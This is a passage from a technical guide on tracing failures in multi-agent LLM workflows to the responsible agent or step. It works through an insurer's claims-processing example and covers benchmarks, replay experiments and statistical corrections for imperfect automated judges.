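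GPT-4.1 is an older model than GPT-5.5, yet it has the higher score, because the two benchmarks set different tasks:

| Benchmark | Origin of the failures | Model | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceElephant, full traces | Natural | GPT-4o | 30% |
| Who&When, assembled teams | Natural | GPT-5.5 | 45% |
| AFTraj | Natural and injected | GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Who&When Pro, ALFAgent runs | Injected | GPT-4.1 | 59% |

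The benchmarks also differ in the length of their runs, their definition of the responsible step and what the judge can read. In AFTraj, for example, the judge reads the log as it grows, and its first alarm counts as its answer. An insurer can compare two judges only by testing them on the same failures, preferably the insurer's own.

### Dependency graphs and trained judges

The three procedures treat the log as a list. With a dependency graph, such as one built from the PROV links described earlier, a search can start at the wrong recommendation and work backwards, checking each step on the way. In case 2041, it would go like this:

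1. Step 5 recommended "refuse". This follows from its only input, the finding "not covered", so the search moves back to step 4.
2. Step 4 used the date of loss, the date of the call-out and the start of cover. Its comparison of the first date with the start of cover is sound, so the search checks where all three dates came from.
3. The start of cover matches the policy database, and the call-out date matches the invoice.
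4. The date of loss doesn't fit the invoice. It came from step 1, whose only input was the claim form, so the search ends there.

A search that stopped at the first mistake it found would end at step 4 instead, where the policy agent missed the contradiction, so the method still needs a definition of responsibility. Its advantage is that it skips irrelevant steps. If only ten of 100 steps fed into the recommendation, the search checks only those ten and passes over unrelated errors, such as a misspelled street name elsewhere in the run.

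*ReCast* describes two such methods. FALAT searches along the dependencies between steps. CHIEF builds a layered graph of causes from the log, works backwards through it, and considers what would have happened if a step had gone differently. CHIEF found the right step in 17 of the 58 Magentic-One failures (29.3%). That is the highest of the five published results that *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) collects for those failures.

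These methods depend on correct links between steps. When a log doesn't record which outputs each step used, the method has to infer them from the text. Under the simplest assumption, that each agent read everything before it, every step depends on all earlier steps and the graph shows only their order. Zhao and colleagues found this on Who&When, where a ranking based on such a graph was identical to a ranking by position.

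Logging each step's full input avoids this problem, but even an accurate graph has no link for an output that no agent produced. In case 2047, the policy agent stopped after a failed weather lookup and produced no finding on cover, so a backward search from the default "refuse" would have no such finding to follow.

Other researchers train a judge on labelled failures. AgenTracer, for example, is a fairly small language model trained partly on runs with injected faults. *ReCast* uses a language model to read the log without generating an answer, then ranks the steps by the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it reads. *ReCast* reports beating the strongest earlier method in its comparison by 5.7 percentage points on the assembled teams and 9.2 on Magentic-One. An insurer could use this method only with a model whose activations it can access, which rules out most commercial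 models.

### When several agents are at fault

In case 2046, the stolen laptop, the extraction agent and the policy agent each made an error. A judge that must name a single agent will miss the other.

The Aegis benchmark asks for the whole set of faulty agents in a conversation. Its main measures are versions of F1, which combines precision (the share of named agents that are faulty) with recall (the share of faulty agents that the judge named):

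F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In case 2046, a judge gets a higher F1 by blaming all three agents than by correctly naming only one of the two at fault. Blaming all three gives a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.80. Naming only the extraction agent gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, for an F1 of 0.67.

Xu and Gao found the same problem across 600 Aegis conversations:

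| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exactly the right set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.0% | 45.1% | 50.0% | 20.7% |
| Blaming every agent | 37.8% | 70.2% | 49.2% | 1.5% |

Blaming every agent would give 100% recall if every name in the benchmark's answers matched an agent in the conversation, but 417 of them don't, often only because of capital letters or stray spaces. Correcting these differences raised GPT-4.1's F1 to 67.3% and the blame-everyone rule's to 62.9%, but the gap was still small. GPT-4.1 led by about 19 points at naming the exact set of responsible agents, both before and after the correction.

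Requiring the judge to name the exact set of faulty agents is a strict test, since a judge that finds two of three gets no credit. Precision is a useful second measure for an insurer that will spend a day investigating each agent the judge names, because it shows what share of those days would be wasted.

### Rules that never read the log

A judge can also get a high score if the decisive step is usually in the same place. Naagarajan and Streif tested this on failed customer-service runs from τ-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer of an airline or a shop. They compared methods that read the run with a rule that always names its last step:

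| Agent's model and task | Always naming the last step | Best method in the main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, retail | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 8B, airline | 88% | 53% |
| Llama 70B, airline | 67% | 31% |
| Gemma 27B, airline | 41% | 44% |
| Qwen 7B, airline | 15% | 32% |

The often-quoted range of 67% to 96% covers only the three Llama sets, and some of those runs are trivial. In 14 of the 34 failed airline runs by Llama 8B, the agent took only one step, so any rule would have picked the correct step.

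Choosing the last step does so well mainly because of how the researchers labelled the runs. Most of these agents failed by giving up while the task was still possible, often by passing the customer to a human. Such a run has no wrong action to label, so the researchers by convention labelled the step where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at or near the end.

Naagarajan and Streif replayed a larger set of 596 failures to check whether the correct actions could still have completed the task after each step. Only 66 failures (11.1%) had a step that made success impossible. The share was 36% for the airline and 2% for the shop. When they scored the position rules on 38 failures with such a step, the best rule was right 44% of the time, compared with 43% for random guessing.

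With other agents and tasks, the share of failures with a verified decisive step ranged from 0% to 87%, so the 11.1% doesn't apply to agents in general. A benchmark that assigns one decisive step to every failure doesn't show this variation.

Some of the judges' low scores arose because they tended to look for an early cause, while the labels marked the point of giving up. Explaining the labelling rule in the prompt raised the accuracy of one judge, Mistral Small 24B, from 41% to 85% on the Llama 8B airline runs and from 5% to 31% on the Llama 70B runs. The judge still didn't beat the last-step rule, but the gain suggests that an insurer should put its own definition of responsibility in the judge's prompt.

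### Subtracting the best position rule

Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting a method's lift instead of its accuracy alone:

lift = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best position-only rule

The position-only rules always select the first, the middle or the last step. Because a rule could score well by luck, the researchers also choose the best one on a random half of the runs, score it on the other half, and average the scores over many such splits.

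RAFFLES, a method that uses a language model to reason about possible faults, identified the right step in 65 of the 126 failures from Who&When's assembled teams, or 51.6%. Always choosing the first step, the best rule based only on position, is right in 20 of those failures, or 15.9%. RAFFLES's lift over that rule is 35.7 percentage points.

They applied this to ten published results and counted a method as clearing the rule if the 95% interval for its lift excluded zero:

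| Method | Failures | Accuracy | Lift in points | Clears the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | Assembled teams | 51.6% | +35.7 | Yes |
| AgenTracer, given the correct answer | Assembled teams | 42.9% | +27.0 | Yes |
| CORRECT | Assembled teams | 38.1% | +22.2 | Yes |
| AgenTracer, without the answer | Assembled teams | 37.3% | +21.4 | Yes |
| Best original Who&When judge | Assembled teams | 25.4% | +9.5 | No |
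| CHIEF | Magentic-One | 29.3% | +17.2 | Yes |
| RAFFLES | Magentic-One | 27.6% | +15.5 | Yes |
| AgenTracer | Magentic-One | 20.7% | +8.6 | No |
| CORRECT | Magentic-One | 17.2% | +5.1 | No |
| Best original Who&When judge | Magentic-One | 8.6% | −3.4 | No |

RAFFLES is the only method that beats the rule on both sets. The size of its advantage on Magentic-One is very uncertain, with an interval of 2 to 29 points, because that set has only 58 failures.

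The result also depends on which rules the judges are compared with. Always naming the second step is right in 26.0% of the assembled teams' failures, slightly more often than the best original judge. GPT-5.5's 45.2% in *CatchBench* is still 19 points above this harder-to-beat rule, so newer models seem to get useful information from the log.

Lifts from different benchmarks are no more comparable than accuracies, because the possible lift depends on how accurate the rule already is. On the Llama 8B retail runs, the last-step rule is right 96% of the time, so even a perfect method could gain only four points. A negative lift also doesn't prove that a method made no use of the log, since a method's answers can be based on a close analysis of the run and still be less accurate than a strong rule's.

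The insurer needs the same check for agents. Suppose it has adjudicated 100 wrong recommendations and found the extraction agent responsible for 60, the policy agent for 30 and the recommendation agent for 10. Always blaming the extraction agent would be right in 60 cases, so a judge that names the right agent in 65 does only five cases better, a difference that could easily be chance.

### What injected errors can represent

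Injecting an error avoids expert disputes about where a failure began, and it can produce thousands of labelled failures at low cost. However, the injected step may differ from its neighbours in ways unrelated to the mistake. Xu and Gao looked for such differences in Who&When Pro, using a simple classifier that scored each step from its own words, without comparing steps.

A classifier that can't compare steps found the faulty step in all 311 ALFAgent runs and in 95% of 3,276 runs from a second system, smolagents. It shouldn't be able to do this if finding the error requires comparison. In one ALFAgent run, the agent decides that a book it has not yet found "has been accounted for", and a reader would normally need the earlier steps to know that this is false. In some injected errors, the agent states the mistake openly, such as when it proposes to use a CD in place of a cellphone. The researchers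 couldn't tell how much the classifier relied on such statements and how much on traces of the injection.

ALFAgent's logs have an even simpler clue. The resumed steps after the injection contain no written reasoning, so the last step with reasoning is the faulty one in 310 of the 311 runs. Xu and Gao trained two small language models on these labels, and both scored almost 100%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps without moving the error, accuracy fell by 98 to 99 points for the smaller model and 31 to 36 for the larger one. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had not been trained on the labels, lost four and nine points respectively.

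If an insurer trained a judge on such data, the judge could get an excellent test score but be useless in practice, because the insurer's real traces contain no injected instruction and no clear point where the reasoning stops.

AFTraj, which mixes both kinds of failure, shows how the mix can decide a comparison:

| Method | 108 injected failures | 55 natural failures | All 163 |
|---|---|---|---|
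| Classifier that reads only the current step | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |

The classifier and GPT-4.1 tie overall only because two-thirds of the failures are injected. On natural failures, the kind an insurer has to investigate, GPT-4.1 is far ahead. Part of the difference between injected and natural failures may come from the tasks, since every coding failure in the test is injected and most natural failures come from other work. When Xu and Gao looked only at the 68 failures on agent tasks, the classifier's advantage on injected errors shrank from 46 points to 12.5, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

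Zhao and colleagues had similar trouble with errors they injected themselves. They set conditions in advance, including that no simple rule could detect the injections and that people confirmed each fault as real. Their first set failed because a rule could detect every edit of one type from the mark it left. Their second set removed that mark but hadn't met all the conditions either, so they used both sets of results only as diagnostics, not to conclude which judge was better. They also left Who&When Pro out of their tests, partly because several of its failures can start from the same run and the released data don't show which ones share a run, so nobody can treat them as independent.

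The insurer can best use injected errors for a narrow test. It could take 50 old claims with correct dates, swap the day and the month in the extraction agent's output, and run the later agents again. A judge that rarely finds the swapped dates is unlikely to find date errors that occur naturally. If the judge finds most of the swaps, the insurer should check that a simple word classifier can't find them too, and then test the judge on natural failures that people have traced to an agent.

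This test can't show how often agents misread dates, because the insurer chose how many dates to swap. The test also covers only faults that somebody has thought of. Before the insurer discovered the truncated report in case 2045, it would have had no reason to inject one.

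## Testing the cause by rerunning the workflow

A judge can read the log of case 2041 and name step 1, where the extraction agent turned 3 April into 4 March. But the log covers only one run, so it can't show whether the agents would have recommended "pay" with the right date. Replay tests this by restoring the run to an earlier point and continuing it with one change. For the misread date, the insurer would:

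1. Restore the claim file, the databases and the agents' settings as they stood just before step 1.
2. Change the date of loss in the extraction agent's output from 4 March to 3 April, and nothing else.
3. Let the same agents, with the same models and prompts, carry out steps 2 to 5 on their own.
4. Repeat this several times, because a language model can answer the same input differently.
5. Do it all again with the original 4 March in place, and compare the outcomes.

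Suppose the insurer continues the run 20 times each way. An adjudicator has already found that "pay" was right, so "pay" counts as success:

| Date of loss in step 1 | "Pay" | "Refuse" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April (corrected) | 19 | 1 |
| 4 March (original) | 6 | 14 |

The second row is the control. In the six control runs that succeeded, the policy agent noticed that the plumber came thirty days after the supposed burst and worked out the real date. The correction raised the success rate from 30% to 95%, or by 65 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 36 to 81 points. Without the control, the insurer would have credited the correction with the full 95% success rate.

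A control matters even more when the correction has no effect. Suppose the insurer instead corrects a misspelled street name and reruns the workflow up to three times. If each run has a 30% chance of returning "pay", there is a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) that at least one will, and the insurer could wrongly conclude that the misspelling caused the refusal.

The control run has to keep the wrong date, because if the insurer restarted the workflow, the extraction agent would read the form again and might get the date right. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) avoids this by continuing every run from the same saved beginning. It compares runs with the rule under test intact, broken and restored. A rule is a more convincing cause if breaking it changes the outcome and restoring it reverses the change.

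### How often an unchanged replay succeeds

The control's success rate varies widely between workflows. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, replayed 50 failed runs from each of seven combinations of system and task. They restored each run to a step that a language model had flagged as an error, then continued it both with the original step and with a correction:

| System and task | Success, unchanged | Success, corrected | Difference in points (95% interval) |
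|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, multiple-choice questions | 1.0% | 47.2% | +46.2 (33.0 to 60.0) |
| MathChat, multiple-choice questions | 1.0% | 42.0% | +41.0 (28.6 to 53.8) |
| ChatDev, multiple-choice questions | 8.0% | 35.8% | +27.8 (15.8 to 39.9) |
| MathChat, olympiad problems | 28.0% | 51.0% | +23.0 (7.9 to 38.4) |
| MathChat, school maths | 42.1% | 49.4% | +7.3 (−3.0 to 17.7) |
| Magentic-One, research questions | 2.7% | 7.6% | +4.9 (−2.9 to 12.8) |
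| MrlX, web research | 9.5% | 5.8% | −3.7 (−11.0 to 2.5) |

On school maths, nearly half of the corrected runs succeeded, not much more than the 42.1% that succeeded with no correction. Runs can also fail by chance. When the researchers replayed 50 successful Magentic-One runs unchanged, only 36.7% succeeded again, so a failure after a correction doesn't prove that the correction was wrong.

The large gains on multiple-choice questions may have occurred because the corrections supplied the answers. The questions were short, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the corrections, while a smaller and weaker model, Qwen3.6-27B, produced some of the runs. A control with the original step can't rule this out. An insurer has the same problem if its correction to step 1 reads "3 April, so the loss is covered". The correction should give only the right date.

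### ReplayRCA

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses this procedure to test models that diagnose failures. The failed runs come from single agents, not teams, working in the simulated back office of an online retailer. In one type of task, the agent must use the current policy rather than an outdated one to work out what compensation a customer is owed for late deliveries.

The diagnosing model reads the whole run and learns that it failed, but not why. It names one step and one replacement action. The software restores the state before that step, carries out the replacement, and lets the original agent continue. To stop the model from coaching the agent, the software discards or shortens any free text in the replacement. The score, called causal repair, is:

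ρ̂(t, a′) = (1/k) × Σ Y_j(t, a′) − (1/k) × Σ Y_j(t, a_t)

- t is the chosen step, a′ the replacement action and a_t the agent's original action at that step.
- k is the number of continuations of each kind, here five.
- Y_j is 1 if continuation j completes the task and 0 if it doesn't.

One failed run shows why the second term is necessary. The agent had refunded a customer's late orders, but its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Thirteen models diagnosed the run, and these are four of their answers:

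| Diagnosing model | Replacement | Success, replaced | Success, original | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | Step 43: send a better email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Step 34: look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Step 34: look up a different order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Step 42: refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

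Gemini's replacement made the outcome worse. When the agent repeated its original refund at step 42, it then wrote a new email and completed the task in three of five runs. With the new refund amount, it never completed the task.

Canale and Soulis tested the 13 models on 62 failures that averaged 66 steps each. Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair score, at 51.3 points (interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at 32.3. The ranking is not reliable, because none of the 78 differences between pairs of models remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, and Haiku's score rose to 47.4 when the researchers raised that setting.

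Grok's corrected runs succeeded 55.8% of the time, so the control removed only 4.5 points. The reduction was small because the researchers had chosen failures that tended to recur. The agent had to fail at least two of three fresh attempts, and an unchanged replay from its first irreversible action had to succeed no more than one time in five. Even so, an unchanged replay from a random step succeeded 27.7% of the time. A random step often comes before the mistake, which probably gives the agent another chance to avoid it.

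The more worrying result for an insurer is that the diagnosis of a single claim can change between runs even when the overall score is fairly stable. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same 62 failures twice, it chose the same step on 74% of them, and its causal repair on a given failure differed by 21 points on average. Its overall score moved by only 3.5 points.

The results come from one simulated business, and a single agent model produced 41 of the 62 failures, so the scoring method is likely to be more useful in other settings than the scores.

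### Why a successful repair may miss the original cause

Causal repair measures whether changing a step makes the run succeed. An error can begin at one step and still be repairable at several later ones. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips reading the policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy at step 5 or correcting the amount at step 40 would fix the run.

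Case 2041 has the same problem. Suppose the insurer also replays steps 4 and 5, with "covered" in place of "not covered" and "pay" in place of "refuse":

| Step replaced | "Pay" with replacement | "Pay" with original | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: date of loss | 19 of 20 | 6 of 20 | +65 |
| 4: finding on cover | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | +100 |
| 5: recommendation | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | +100 |

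Step 1, where the error began, has the lowest score because the policy agent still had a chance to recover from the error. Step 5 has a perfect score even though the recommendation agent made no mistake. The insurer therefore can't find the responsible agent by picking the step with the highest causal repair score. It has to check which steps contain a mistake and then apply its chosen definition. The earliest mistake whose correction clearly helps is at step 1.

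A rerun can succeed without fixing the original error. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that was asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The first run failed because the web pages it read didn't contain the weather records. A complete rerun also lacked the records, but it used general historical patterns to answer 30%, and the evaluator accepted the answer. Reviewers should therefore read the rerun itself as well as its result.

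Luan and colleagues also found that up to three plain, complete reruns fixed only 6.9% of 536 failures in three multi-agent systems. When they reran 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 reruns failed.

### Letting the agent decide again

Shah's Causal Agent Replay can test a step even when the investigator doesn't know the right correction. It keeps the earlier steps as recorded, has the agent decide again at the chosen step, and lets the run continue. It repeats this many times to estimate how often the run now fails, with a confidence interval. It can also force a particular action, change a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model.

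The difficulty is that every later step also happens again. Suppose the extraction agent reads the date in case 2041 correctly half the time when it tries again. As before, the run ends in "pay" 95% of the time with the right date and 30% with the wrong one. A fresh decision at step 1 then leads to "pay" in 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 30% = 62.5% of runs:

| Step | "Pay" if the agent decides again | "Pay" if it repeats the original output | Difference in points |
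|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 30% | 32.5 |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 3 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 4 | 30% | 0% | 30 |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

In the first column of results, steps 2 and 3 look like causes of the refusal, although neither contains an error. They seem to matter only because the policy agent then redoes step 4. Shah's remedy is to use the point of commitment described earlier, the latest step with a clear effect, which is step 4 here. That rule finds the last chance to save the run, but it misses the misread date.

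Subtracting a control identifies both errors and rules out steps 2 and 3 as causes. The control needs no extra runs, because repeating the original output at one step is the same experiment as letting the agent decide again at the next step.

Shah validated the method on two artificial models with known causes. In one, the middle of three steps determined the outcome, and the method identified that step. The other was the Shapley value test described earlier. Neither test involved a working agent, and the method doesn't cover tools with real side effects. An insurer should first try it on failures with known causes, such as dates it has deliberately swapped.

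### When the restored state is wrong

All of these comparisons assume that the restored run starts from the same state as the original. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) shows that a convincing check can miss a difference between the two states.

The researchers used a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. Computers usually use a long fixed sequence of numbers to decide such random events. A seed selects the sequence, and each draw moves one place along it. The researchers saved the environment at 24 points and restored five copies from each save. A fixed script, with no language model, then continued the live run and the copies.

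The five copies matched one another at all 24 points, but they differed from the live run at 9 points when tools failed 5% of the time and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state didn't include the position in the random sequence, so every copy restarted from the same wrong place. Once the researchers also restored that position, the copies matched the live run at all 24 points.

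An insurer would make the same mistake if it checked its replay by restoring a claim twice and comparing the copies. It needs to compare a restored run with the original, and to compare more than the final results. The final grade in this experiment never changed, even when the sequence of failures did, because the script kept retrying failed calls. Whether such differences would change the behaviour of an agent that uses a language model is untested.

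Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who attributes a failure to something earlier in a run should report a "replay certificate", the measured rate at which restored runs agree with reference runs when nothing is edited. The acceptable rate should be set in advance. A claim about one exact sequence of events needs an exact match. A claim about success rates needs similar rates in restored and uninterrupted runs, within a stated margin. They don't apply this proposal in their own two measurements.

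For case 2041, the insurer wants to compare how often the agents recommend "pay", so the second kind of certificate is enough. The insurer could run a set of test claims normally, run them again with a save and restore before step 4, and compare how often each set of runs ends in "pay".

The result also depends on what has to match. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They used no language model, so the agents' choices couldn't vary. They tried the settings that the original runs had declared, and then a version that reset the random number generator before every interaction:

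| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset each time |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Verdict only | 70 | 70 |

The gap is 26 runs under the strictest rule, but it shrinks to four when printed text is ignored. Most of the mismatches came from text about when a login expired. The other four were real differences in the phone app's data, which the verdict didn't reflect. The final state of one run is unknown.

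Even the strictest rule missed hidden differences. Two restored copies of one run passed every check, but the current login token, the code that proves a user has signed in, matched an earlier token in one copy and was new in the other. When the researchers logged out with the current token, the earlier token stopped working only in the first copy. An agent that continued from the two copies could have had access in one and not in the other. Liu and Lu tested only one old version of AppWorld and didn't measure whether such differences lead to wrong diagnoses.

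Restoration can also fail without an error message. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp replaced AppWorld's database files with saved copies, the program kept using the version in its memory. Liu and Lu found that ten runs that matched before grading appeared not to match if the databases were exported after the grading program had run. The insurer should save the state before any checking software runs.

### What replay needs from the log

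The audit trail described earlier is a good start, because it includes each agent's full input, output, prompt and model version. Replay also needs the state that the agents' messages don't contain:

- the databases and files as they stood at the start of the run, and at any step from which the insurer may want to restart
- the clock time, login tokens and position in any random sequence
- the settings that control how the model chooses its words
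- the observed order of events, if agents worked at the same time

Luan and colleagues' software restarts the system and supplies the recorded answer each time the system calls a model or tool before the step under test. It first checks that the new request matches the recorded one, and stops if it doesn't. All calls from the tested step onwards are live. *Chronicle* (2026) takes a similar approach and explains its main limit, which is that a recorded answer is a faithful substitute only if it depended solely on the recorded input. A policy lookup, for example, also depends on the database's contents at that moment.

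Restoring the beginning of a run doesn't always reproduce its ending. Luan and colleagues' software restored steps that all matched the record, but it reproduced the same failure in 80.8% of attempts. Complete reruns did so in 68.0%. The software's advantage was 10 percentage points when it could reuse only two or three steps and 26 points when it could reuse at least nine. A five-step run such as case 2041 would therefore benefit less than a long investigation.

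### What can't be replayed

A recorded answer is useful only while the agents make the same requests. After the insurer corrects the date in a storm claim, the policy agent may request the weather for 3 April, but the log holds only the weather for 4 March. The insurer then has to use the live service, which may have changed. One of Luan and colleagues' replays failed to repeat the original events because Wikipedia refused a request it had answered the first time. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) also lists irreversible operations as a limit. The insurer must block real payments and emails during a replay, and blocking them has the same drawbacks as in a silent run.

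When an agent clicks through ordinary software, a replay can also fall out of step with the recording because a screen may load faster or slower than before. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) retries the replay up to three times when this happens.

Models that run on a supplier's servers may not repeat their answers even with identical settings. Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent requests to one such model with the same seed, and none of four comparable calls gave the same answer, while all 34 calls did on a server they controlled. Four calls is a tiny sample, and the supplier may have ignored the seed. A model's temperature controls how much its wording varies, but setting it to zero doesn't guarantee a repeat either. At zero, one of Luan and colleagues' systems gave three different answers from an identical beginning.

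If the model is still available, the insurer can account for this variation by running many continuations and comparing rates. If the supplier has withdrawn the model, a replay with its successor tests a different workflow.

A replay should end at the agents' recommendation, because the handler's decision can't be replayed. The handler who paid case 2041 will remember the claim, and a colleague would bring different habits and knowledge. The insurer could measure the average effect of correcting the recommendation by showing the original to one random group of handlers and the corrected version to another, but that wouldn't show what this handler would have done.

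### What an investigator can claim without replay

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. That is right about how a language model would have responded to a different input. But an investigator can still establish much of what happened in case 2041 from the documents and the trace:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
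|---|---|
| The extraction agent recorded the wrong date | Claim form, invoice and the output of step 1 |
| The policy agent received that date and based its finding on it | Input and output of step 4 |
| The real date falls after the start of cover | The two dates |
| With the right date, the agents would probably have recommended "pay" | Replay with a control |

If a program with fixed rules had compared the dates, the investigator could work out by hand how it would have answered with the corrected date. Because step 4 used a language model, the trace is enough to show that the wrong date was in the policy agent's input and is consistent with its finding, but not enough to show that the wrong date caused the refusal.

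The insurer doesn't have to replay every failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp would also accept a log-based method if someone has validated it against replays of a representative set of failures and reported its errors. The insurer could replay a random sample of the failures it can restore and measure how often correcting the step its judge identifies works better than the control. That accuracy may not hold for failures the insurer can't restore, since those are more likely to involve outside services, missing records or withdrawn models.

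## From disagreements to an error rate for each agent

To turn the paired records and traces into an error rate for each agent, the insurer has to work through six steps in order:

1. Select claims for review: all 70 disagreements and a random 93 of the 930 agreements.
2. Have an adjudicator decide which answer was right on each claim.
3. Set aside the 30 disagreements in which only the handler was wrong.
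4. Trace each remaining error to an agent, under the insurer's chosen definition of responsibility.
5. Count the errors by agent. Each error found among the agreements counts as ten.
6. Divide each count by the number of claims on which that agent could have made such an error.

The third step is necessary because every override looks like an agent error, even when the agents were right. A judge that is told a run failed and must name an agent will name one anyway. If the insurer skipped this step, 30 of its 70 investigations would be into errors that never happened.

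After the third step, 47 reviewed claims remain, which stand for the estimated 110 agent errors. Suppose experts trace all 47:

| Responsible agent | Disagreements | Reviewed agreements | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 10 | 2 | 10 + 20 = 30 |
| Policy | 30 | 4 | 30 + 40 = 70 |
| No single agent | 0 | 1 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| Total | 40 | 7 | 110 |

The third row is for claims like case 2046, the stolen laptop, where two agents each made an error that was enough on its own to cause the refusal. The number of claims in this row depends on how responsibility is defined. Du and Chen also ran live tests on a workflow for school maths problems, with injected faults. They counted an agent as jointly responsible if it had a duty to check another's work and failed to do so, and 138 of 145 failures were joint. (They give the range across three sets of failures as 95% to 98%, but in one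 set 43 of 47 were joint, or 91%.) Under that rule, an insurer that required its policy agent to check dates would also class case 2041 as joint.

A workflow can fail even when no agent is at fault. Andrew Ng's *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 2* describes workflows in which each step performs well but the whole workflow does worse than a person would. Ng suggests that such a workflow may divide the task too rigidly.

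### Correcting for wrong attributions

Now suppose the insurer uses an automated method instead of experts for the 100 errors that have one responsible agent. The method is right on 80% of extraction errors and 60% of policy errors:

| True source | Errors | Method names extraction | Method names policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Policy | 70 | 28 | 42 |
| Total | 100 | 52 | 48 |

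The insurer sees only the totals, 52 and 48, and would probably start by repairing the wrong agent. If it knows how accurate the method is, it can work backwards. With E as the true number of extraction errors:

52 = 0.8E + 0.4(100 − E), so E = (52 − 40) / 0.4 = 30

That leaves 70 for the policy agent. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the general form of this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, for language models that grade answers:

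θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1) = (0.52 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.30

- θ is the true share of errors that belong to the extraction agent.
- p is the share that the method assigns to it.
- q₁ is the method's accuracy on extraction errors, and q₀ its accuracy on policy errors.

The denominator measures how well the method distinguishes the two agents. Here it is 0.4, and dividing by 0.4 multiplies any mistake in the numerator by 2.5. If the method were right on 65% of policy errors instead of 60%, the same count of 52 would give an estimate of 38 extraction errors, and at 55% it would give 20. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found this kind of correction unstable at a denominator of about 0.44, which is slightly better than the insurer's.

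The insurer can only estimate the method's accuracy, by comparing its answers with errors that experts have traced by hand. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the resulting uncertainty. These intervals treat the 52 as exact:

| Errors traced by hand for each agent | 95% interval for extraction's share of the 100 errors |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0 to 68 |
| 100 | 11 to 47 |
| 200 | 17 to 42 |

With 20 hand-traced errors for each agent, the insurer can't tell which agent caused more of the failures. Running the method on thousands more claims wouldn't help much, because more automated answers reduce the uncertainty in p but not the uncertainty in the method's measured accuracy (*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, 2026).

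If the method gets all ten hand-traced extraction errors right, q₁ appears to be 100% with no uncertainty, even though ten is a small sample. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) avoids this by using a probability distribution for the accuracy instead of the raw score. For ten out of ten, the same calculation gives a 95% interval that starts at about 78%.

With more agents, the insurer needs a table of how often the method gives each possible answer for each true cause. Three agents and "no single agent" make four causes and four answers, so the table has 16 entries, and the insurer has to estimate them all from the same hand-traced errors.

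### When to trace the errors by hand

This insurer doesn't need the automated method. Tracing the 47 claims by hand would take 21 hours at the pace of the experts who labelled the Who&When failures. That is less work than tracing 200 errors for each agent to measure the method's accuracy.

For an insurer with thousands of errors, the choice is harder. Suppose it can afford to have experts trace a random 40 errors, and it runs the method on all of them. It can use the 40 in four ways:

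| Use of the 40 hand-traced errors | Margin on extraction's share, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Measure the method's accuracy and apply the correction above | ±36 |
| Subtract the method's average excess from its total | ±17 |
| Ignore the method and use the 40 alone | ±14 |
| Combine the 40 with the method's answers, at the best weight | ±13 |

The second approach is called prediction-powered inference. If the method names the extraction agent in 21 of the 40 errors and experts do so in 12, the method's share is 22.5 points too high, so the insurer subtracts that from the method's share for all errors. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples this approach always has a smaller variance than the accuracy correction. The fourth approach, a refinement they also analyse, improves on using the 40 expert-reviewed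 errors alone by only about one point here, because the method adds little information.

Under Lee and colleagues' formula, a method would have to be right on about 87% of each kind of error before the accuracy correction matched hand tracing for a 30–70 split. They tested how well seven language models could judge which chatbot answer people preferred, and none was accurate enough to beat using the human labels alone. On another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to do so.

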